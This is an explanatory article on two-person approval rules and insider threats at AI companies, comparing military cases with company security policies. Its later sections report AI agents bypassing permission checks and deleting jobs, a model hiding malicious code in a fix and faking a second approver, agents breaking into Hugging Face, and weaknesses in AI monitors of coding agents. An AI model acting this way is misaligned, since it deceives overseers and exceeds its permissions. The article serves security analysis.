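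Several other controls limit what someone can do after getting access. Employees with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and software blocks them from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) described this limit when the company announced it.

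The limit on outbound data works because the weights of a large model take up terabytes. Suppose they fill 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 10 gigabytes an hour without setting off an alarm. The theft would take 200 hours, or more than eight days, which gives the security team time to notice it. The same limit does little to protect a short document that explains how to train the model.

### Which insiders Anthropic excludes

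These controls belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. On May 14, 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the security standard excluded all sophisticated insiders from its scope, rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

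Anthropic calls insiders "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore includes protection against employees without such access, such as someone in the accounts department, but not against the people whose requests the second employee approves.

The people Anthropic excludes still need the approval, but by excluding them the company acknowledges that it can't promise its controls would stop them. The definition also allows for employees with persistent access. The company's early proposal was meant to abolish such access, though the definition doesn't show that any employees still have it.

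*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether the company meets even this standard, which is supposed to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. It is hard to separate those teams from the insiders the standard excludes, because a rival's spies could recruit an employee with access, as Walker recruited Whitworth.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, says that Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and added that no leading AI developer could currently stop them. Anthropic again listed two-party approval among its ten controls, but it redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six.

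### Company plans and industry recommendations

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide measures, because careful companies could fall behind less careful ones.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
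|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Guard against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 | Probably about RAND level 4 |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Probably about RAND level 4, with protection against insiders who have the most access |

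In the last case, the recommended controls would cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO." In that respect they are stricter than most of the military rules, because a Navy commander can order a safe opened and an Air Force headquarters could waive two-person integrity. But they are only a recommendation, and they apply only once AI can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

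Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Some are meant to keep it in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It has separately promised that if it has or will soon have a model this capable, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

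Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. This resembles the laboratory cameras that biologists preferred to a second scientist, except that an AI could review all the recordings.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies differ a good deal in how much they disclose about security.

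*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a 2024 OpenAI article, describes a rule that more than one person had to approve an employee's access to storage holding model weights. That access expired after a set time. OpenAI has since cited stricter controls on access and outbound data, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do. When a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Safeguards during development matter for insider risk because employees can access a model long before the public can.

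*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review, criticized OpenAI for not discussing which attackers it expected to withstand and which it did not. The reviewer also wanted it to be "really hard even for staff to download the model weights." In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a separate section on managing security risks.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the older framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

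Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. The framework sets out capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, is positive about a stricter security standard called "Security Level 2+" but describes the new governance section as thin. It also finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

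Meta has focused more on limiting how many people can access a dangerous model. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* allowed only a core research team to access a model that reached the high-risk threshold, and only a small number of experts to access one that reached the critical threshold. Meta has since replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Access limits like these reduce the number of people who could steal a model, but each person with access may still be able to act alone.

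xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed in 2025 that its information security could stop a motivated attacker who had no state behind them from stealing critical model information. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes this claim and argues that the framework as a whole reduces risk very little. The company's newer document, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dates from June 30 and concentrates on how models behave, including how easily users can get around their safeguards and whether they tend to deceive people.

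### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company was of trade secrets, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of them to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

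According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. At 100 kilobytes a page, two thousand pages would come to 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example.

The indictment also alleged that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building's entrance, which made it look as if Ding was at work when he was in China. The allegation doesn't imply that the colleague knew about the copying. Like the NSA employee who lent Snowden a certificate, the colleague may have thought it was a small favor. A door log records whose badge was scanned, so a two-person rule that relied on that log could have counted Ding as present.

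In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On August 20 a federal judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, and the judge did not think it proved that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

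In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese start-up investor. Ding was appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge's description makes what the case shows about security more worrying, because a disorganized thief copied files for about eleven months and kept them for several more before he resigned.

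### Changes to Grok's instructions

A two-person rule can also protect what a model tells people. Companies give a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. One employee who can edit the prompt can alter the answers millions of users get without changing the model's weights.

In February 2025 users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

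On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization and circumvented its review process for such changes. The company did not publicly name the person. It promised to add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

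Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a change, but only if the published version matches the one in use, and usually only after the change has affected users.

In July 2025, less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to code that fed instructions to the bot. The company did not call this update unauthorized, so a second person may well have reviewed it. If so, the July failure was more like a nurse approving a wrong dose than an employee avoiding the check.

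### Contractors and agents at Anthropic

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work. The key also gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

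*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what is probably the same incident, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The two-party rule for weights did not cover this, because using a model does not require a copy of its weights. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, but it could not have cut off someone who had stolen a copy.

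A second problem on the same vendors' platforms was a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, turned off both the filters that block dangerous biology questions and the log of what those filters would have caught. About 50,000 people used the models this way, in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

AI systems can also act as insiders. The August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the employee's use nor the additional agents were monitored, and staff learned what had happened from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record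 that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

In another case, an AI tried to act as its own second approver. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models with internet access and their normal safeguards off. In ten of 122 runs, the models took unauthorized action against real targets. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 offered a real software project a useful bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to make it look as if someone else approved of the change. As with shared administrator passwords, one actor controlled both accounts. A project that accepts approval only from people its maintainers already know would not have counted the second account.

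### Who writes and approves the code

The most common two-person rule at software companies is code review, in which a second person reads a change before it joins the shared code. Code review also protects model weights, because without it one person could change the software that controls access to them and remove the requirement for a second approver.

By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In October Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too. About 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. That figure doesn't measure independent approval, because a person who steers an AI is more like the author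 of the change than a second person checking it. It also doesn't mean that the other 12% went in without human review.

In February 2026 Anthropic said humans review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. Those codebases contain the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model also reads proposed changes and looks for errors, security holes and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does.

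Anthropic says Claude's review is in addition to the human one, and that the second approver for access to weights is an employee. On a plain reading, an AI reviewer did not count as the second party in either case.

The human check is much weaker while the AI is working. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually has to ask before running a command the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic concedes that this review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Almost all the commands are harmless, so people stop reading them carefully, just as nurses stop checking doses carefully after confirming a thousand correct ones. Most users also let the agent change code without asking.

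A second AI therefore monitors the first. In February it checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. In one test it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, which other models filtered and summarized. A human researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August the number of cases reaching human reviewers had risen to about 50 a week. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the time of the August report.

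### The audit deadlines

Outsiders will soon have more opportunity to check these rules. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

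What the auditors test will matter as much as whether the companies hire them. Anthropic already promises a third-party review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked. A reviewer could confirm that every request for access to weights had a second approval without finding out whether any approver had ever refused one. The NSA's auditors learned more than this kind of review would show because they tried the doors of the server racks.

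The order of the deadlines may also cause trouble. Unless the standards come early, the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum controls the auditors should expect to find.

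## What the cases predict for AI companies

Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, and those auditors will have to decide where to look first. The military and intelligence cases are a reasonable guide to where two-person rules fail and how long the failures last.

| Case | What failed | How long it lasted | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ring, US Navy | Nobody stayed with the person handling the cipher keys | About 17 years | Walker's former wife |
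| Conrad ring, US Army | Colleagues in the same office joined the spying | About 17 years, counting from Szabo's first sales | The CIA, which learned that Moscow had the war plans |
| Minuteman unlock code | Crews already had what higher command was meant to withhold | About 15 years | SAC knew, and a former launch officer told the public in 2004 |
| Alpha flight at Malmstrom, 1962 | Both launch crews sat in one room | Six or seven weeks | SAC had asked for it |
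| Exam cheating at Malmstrom | Officers did not report each other | Two years | Agents investigating drugs |
| Warheads flown from Minot, 2007 | Crews did not look at the missiles | Over 36 hours, after years of shortcuts | The crew that unloaded them |
| Snowden, NSA | Nobody had to approve his copying, and a colleague lent him access | Nine or ten months | Snowden disclosed it himself |
| Vault 7, CIA | Users shared administrator passwords and nobody monitored them | About a year | WikiLeaks announced it |
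| NSA data centers after 2013 | The agency did not finish its two-person rule | More than nine years | Inspectors general |

Only the Minot flight came to light because someone carried out the check that the procedure required.

### Seven predictions

At companies with several computing clusters, auditors are likely to find copies of model weights that one person can reach without approval. Backups and copies made for experiments are as useful to a thief as the original, and the files Schulte copied at the CIA were backups. Auditors could spot such a copy by looking for a file of about the right size that is missing from the company's list of protected weights. The prediction would be wrong if a company kept every copy on a few monitored systems. The prediction is almost certain to hold for know-how. RAND's report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress,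 notes that companies can centralize weights, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise.

Employees will share credentials where approval is slow and the work is urgent, as one of Snowden's colleagues did. This is most likely during overnight repairs, when the only other approver is asleep, and with automated accounts that a whole team needs. If both halves of an approval come from one computer, or an account is in use while its owner is on a plane, someone has probably shared their credentials.

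Waivers will probably cluster before deadlines. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, drew on failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies, and found that managers are often tempted to have employees bend security rules to meet a deadline. General Power did much the same in October 1962. At an AI company the deadline will usually be a model release, so an auditor can plot waivers by date and look for a peak in the weeks before each release. Waivers without an end date deserve the most attention. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before announcing Claude Opus 4, which fits the pattern, although this was a change to a published policy and not a waiver.

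Companies will also declare controls complete too early when they face an outside deadline and have no written standard for what "complete" means. The NSA did this, and the AI companies will be in the same position in January. One sign is that a company declared a control complete before the standard for it was written. Another is that the control passes tests only when staff know they are coming. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, a security contractor told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. According to Bunn and Sagan, the guard force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses before an inspector general exposed the cheating.

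Where almost every request is legitimate, approvers will stop reading them. An auditor would see approvals made seconds after the request and approvers who have never refused anyone. This prediction has the best evidence, because researchers have planted errors for nurses to catch and counted how many they missed. Guards can do the same with alarms. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, crossed four fences at Y-12 and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

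Leaders with the authority to set a rule aside will sometimes do so, and their reasons may be respectable. In 1984, after Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she thought removing people of one community would make a mockery of her claim to be secular. On October 31, two of the guards killed her together. The prediction should hold at an AI company where the chief executive can dismiss the head of security or has their own emergency account. One sign would be that the security staff cannot name any executive request they turned down. The evidence for this prediction is thinner, since most commanders in the older cases had formal permission to do what they did.

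Finally, if someone copies weights and leaves the originals in place, the company will probably hear of it first from an outsider, as the CIA did. An auditor can check this for smaller incidents by looking in the incident log for when the access began, when the company found out, and who told it. Public timelines are a poor substitute, because a company that finds out early but tells the public late looks the same from outside as one that finds out late. In a letter of September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its AI agents might have used outside websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. The letter cited researchers who thought OpenAI had known about one hijacked German site by June. If they are right, OpenAI found out early and disclosed late.

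### A model of one attempt

Some made-up figures help to show which of these failures matter most. Suppose that an insider tries to misuse an access that needs a second person. That person is absent 5% of the time. When present, they are complicit 1% of the time, and otherwise they miss a wrong act 30% of the time. The insider's chance of success is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 34.2%.

The table shows what happens when a company improves one figure and leaves the other two alone.

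| Figure improved | Insider's chance if the company halves it | If the company gets it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Absence (5%) | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Complicity (1%) | 33.8% | 33.5% |
| Missing a wrong act (30%) | 20.1% | 6.0% |

Attention matters far more than absence or complicity, mostly because the assumed miss rate is so large. A one-point change in the miss rate also has a bigger effect (0.94 points) than a one-point change in absence (0.69) or complicity (0.67).

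The 30% miss rate is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figure. With the nurses' miss rates from the insulin simulation, 0% for the wrong drug and 67% for the wrong dose, an insider's chance of success would range from 6% to 69%.

Bunn raised this kind of objection to Sagan's arithmetic about guards. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn multiplied by 0.85 for each extra guard instead of subtracting, and the force never collapsed. He noted that no public data showed which version was right, and recommended collecting some through mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force. An AI company can collect such data much more cheaply by sending its approvers a few requests each month that they ought to refuse and counting the refusals.

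### An insider who chooses the moment

The formula assumes that the insider acts at random, which a sensible thief would not do. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass two radiation monitors on the way to and from a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, radiation from isotope work in the next building set off the more sensitive monitor, so the staff switched it off. Everyone inside knew this and could wait for a Thursday to steal, so the monitor gave little protection against insiders even though it was on for four working days out of five.

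The same applies to the 5% of accesses with no second person. If the insider can tell when the partner is away, he waits 20 accesses on average and has a 95% chance of an opportunity within 60. Reducing absence to 1% only makes him wait five times as long. The absence rate, which hardly mattered for an attempt at a random time, is the most important figure when the insider can wait. The only good remedy is to make access impossible when nobody else is there.

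An insider can also choose his approver. Suppose half the approvers miss 5% of wrong acts and the other half miss 55%. The average is still 30%, but an insider who always goes to the careless half succeeds 58% of the time. Assigning approvers at random would remove this advantage.

Under the earlier assumptions, a traitor looking for an accomplice has a 25% chance of getting an agreement before anyone reports him, which is worse than his 34% chance if he relies on an honest partner's inattention. That may be one reason neither the Walker nor the Conrad ring seems to have recruited anyone to get around a two-person rule. Ignoring collusion would still be a mistake. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded facilities in which about 10% involved several insiders, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a separate survey rated such a conspiracy as highly credible.

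Theft that takes several sessions should be harder, and Anthropic's limit on outbound data is meant to make several sessions necessary. If failures are unrelated across five sessions, the insider's chance of getting through all of them is 0.342⁵, or about 0.5%. But if the 30% stands for approvers who never look, and the insider uses the same approver each time, five sessions succeed almost as often as one, about 31% of the time. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule, but adding a third person has the same problem. In the model, a second checker whose failures were unrelated to the first one's would cut the insider's chance to about 12%, but colleagues who share an office and a workload tend to be careless about the same things.

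### How far the comparison holds

Software almost entirely removes one of the three failures, the absent approver. If a system requires a second approval to release a file, an approver's absence only causes a delay. In the model, this lowers the insider's chance of success from 34% to 31%. It also stops an insider who waits for an empty room. But it doesn't make approvers more attentive, and may make them less so, because someone approving a request on a screen sees only the stated reason, whereas a sailor beside an open safe would see a camera.

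Companies can also fix problems with access faster than armed forces can. Changing the Minuteman codes used to require opening every silo, whereas an AI company can cancel everyone's access in an afternoon. This helps with shared passwords and forgotten accounts, but not after someone steals a model's weights, because the company can't change the stolen copy.

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, because the copy keeps working, although it loses value as better models appear. Walker, by contrast, had to keep copying new keys, and each delivery was another chance for someone to catch him.

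AI companies' staff have not gone through military vetting, but this is probably a smaller weakness than it looks, since Walker, Conrad, Snowden and Teixeira all held clearances. Vetting also gets worse as more people need it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 5.1 million Americans held clearances in 2014, and that governments tend to classify more after a leak, which leads to more clearances and less reliable checks. A company that gives only a few dozen people access to its weights could monitor them more closely than the Pentagon can monitor millions.

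The comparison is weakest when the second person is an AI. An AI reviewer does not get bored after a thousand harmless requests, so the nurses' results may not apply to it at all. But two reviewers built on the same model may have the same blind spots, in which case the second adds as little as another crew reading the same paperwork at Minot. The company can test for this by giving both reviewers the same planted changes and counting how many both miss. Reviewers that read an agent's written reasoning also depend on that reasoning remaining readable. According to the letter from Senator Blumenthal's office, OpenAI has acknowledged that its Astra model will be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

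People who write about AI security have already borrowed from nuclear security, and some recommend two-party control as a proven first step. Bunn and Sagan would probably approve, since they wrote for managers of nuclear sites but used cases from casinos and drug makers, because the same habits turn up in very different organizations. RAND's report on model weights is more cautious about any single measure, calling it "highly challenging" to avoid significant security gaps and saying this takes a broad set of practices. The companion report on algorithmic insights gives a better reason for doubt, which is that much of what an AI company would least like to lose is in its researchers' heads. Every military rule in the table protected something that people could put in a safe, a silo or a server room.

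### Whether the second person feels free to object

In the model, a wrong act fails as soon as the second person notices it, but in practice that person still has to refuse or report it. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Of those insiders, 97% had already worried a supervisor or coworker, and the organization had ignored the signs. The study covered only saboteurs, so it does not show how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. Still, noticing a problem seems to be easier than acting on it. If 20% of the people who notice a wrong act say nothing, the insider's chance of succeeding in the model rises from 34% to 47%.

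Three dismissals at OpenAI bear on how large that share might be. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside group that examined the incident.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says each did so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*,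 2026). It has not disclosed what the three did (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put it in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting, and IT had not removed that access when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive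 within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the details. A company that guards valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have good reasons for keeping the details private. But colleagues who don't know what the offense was have to guess, and cautious ones will avoid anything that might resemble it. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Teixeira's colleagues withheld some of what they knew from security officials because they feared an overreaction to him, and employees who fear an overreaction to themselves have a stronger reason to keep quiet.

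Korbak and colleagues go further and write that their former coworkers are already afraid to speak. Three people who have just lost their jobs are not well placed to measure this. They mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, which NPR dates to July, so many were willing to disagree in public before the firings. But signing alongside hundreds of others is much easier than refusing a request from one's boss. Comparing how often employees refused access or raised concerns in the months before and after October would be more useful. The researchers' request that OpenAI set out in writing how staff may work with outside organizations is sensible whoever is right about the dismissals.

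In an earlier dispute of this kind, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says HR gave him an official warning over the memo. OpenAI later fired him, and the main reason it gave was that he had leaked information to outside researchers. There is no sign that the people in either dispute were acting as second approvers, so both are indirect evidence about two-person rules. Aschenbrenner's case is more relevant because he was objecting to the security of the weights themselves.

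If Wang's account is accurate, it also illustrates a more ordinary failure, in which an employee said she no longer needed her access but kept it. An auditor could measure how often this happens by checking how long each person keeps access after a request to remove it.

### The failures nobody hears about

Every case in the table is a failure that became public. An agency may keep quiet about a theft that a second person stopped, and if a partner's presence deters someone, there is nothing to record. The table also omits spies who were never caught. The cases can therefore show how two-person rules fail, but not how often.

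No unauthorized launch of an American nuclear weapon is known, which is the best evidence that the rules work. How much this proves depends on how many people have tried. If only three crews had tried, a safeguard that fails 34% of the time, like the one in the model, would still have stopped all three with a probability of 0.658³, or about 29%. Sagan, in CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, calls the military's and the nuclear industry's programs for screening and monitoring staff effective but not perfect, and warns that relative success can lead to overconfidence.

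Selection bias affects some of these predictions more than others. It barely affects the prediction that approvers will stop reading, because the hospital researchers counted successes along with failures. It could badly distort the prediction about outsiders. Insiders whose colleagues stop them on the first day seldom become famous, so the well-known cases are bound to include many in which everyone nearby missed the theft. Alert approvers could catch most attempts to steal model weights, and companies could quietly dismiss the people responsible, but the public would still hear mainly about the attempts that a journalist or a foreign government revealed.

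When a nuclear reactor has a safety problem, the plant analyzes the cause and shares the lessons with other operators through bodies such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for nuclear security in 2014 and urged countries to create a similar system. If AI companies set up such an exchange, they would have to report the attempts that a second person stopped as well as the ones that succeeded, because calculating how often the rule fails requires both numbers.
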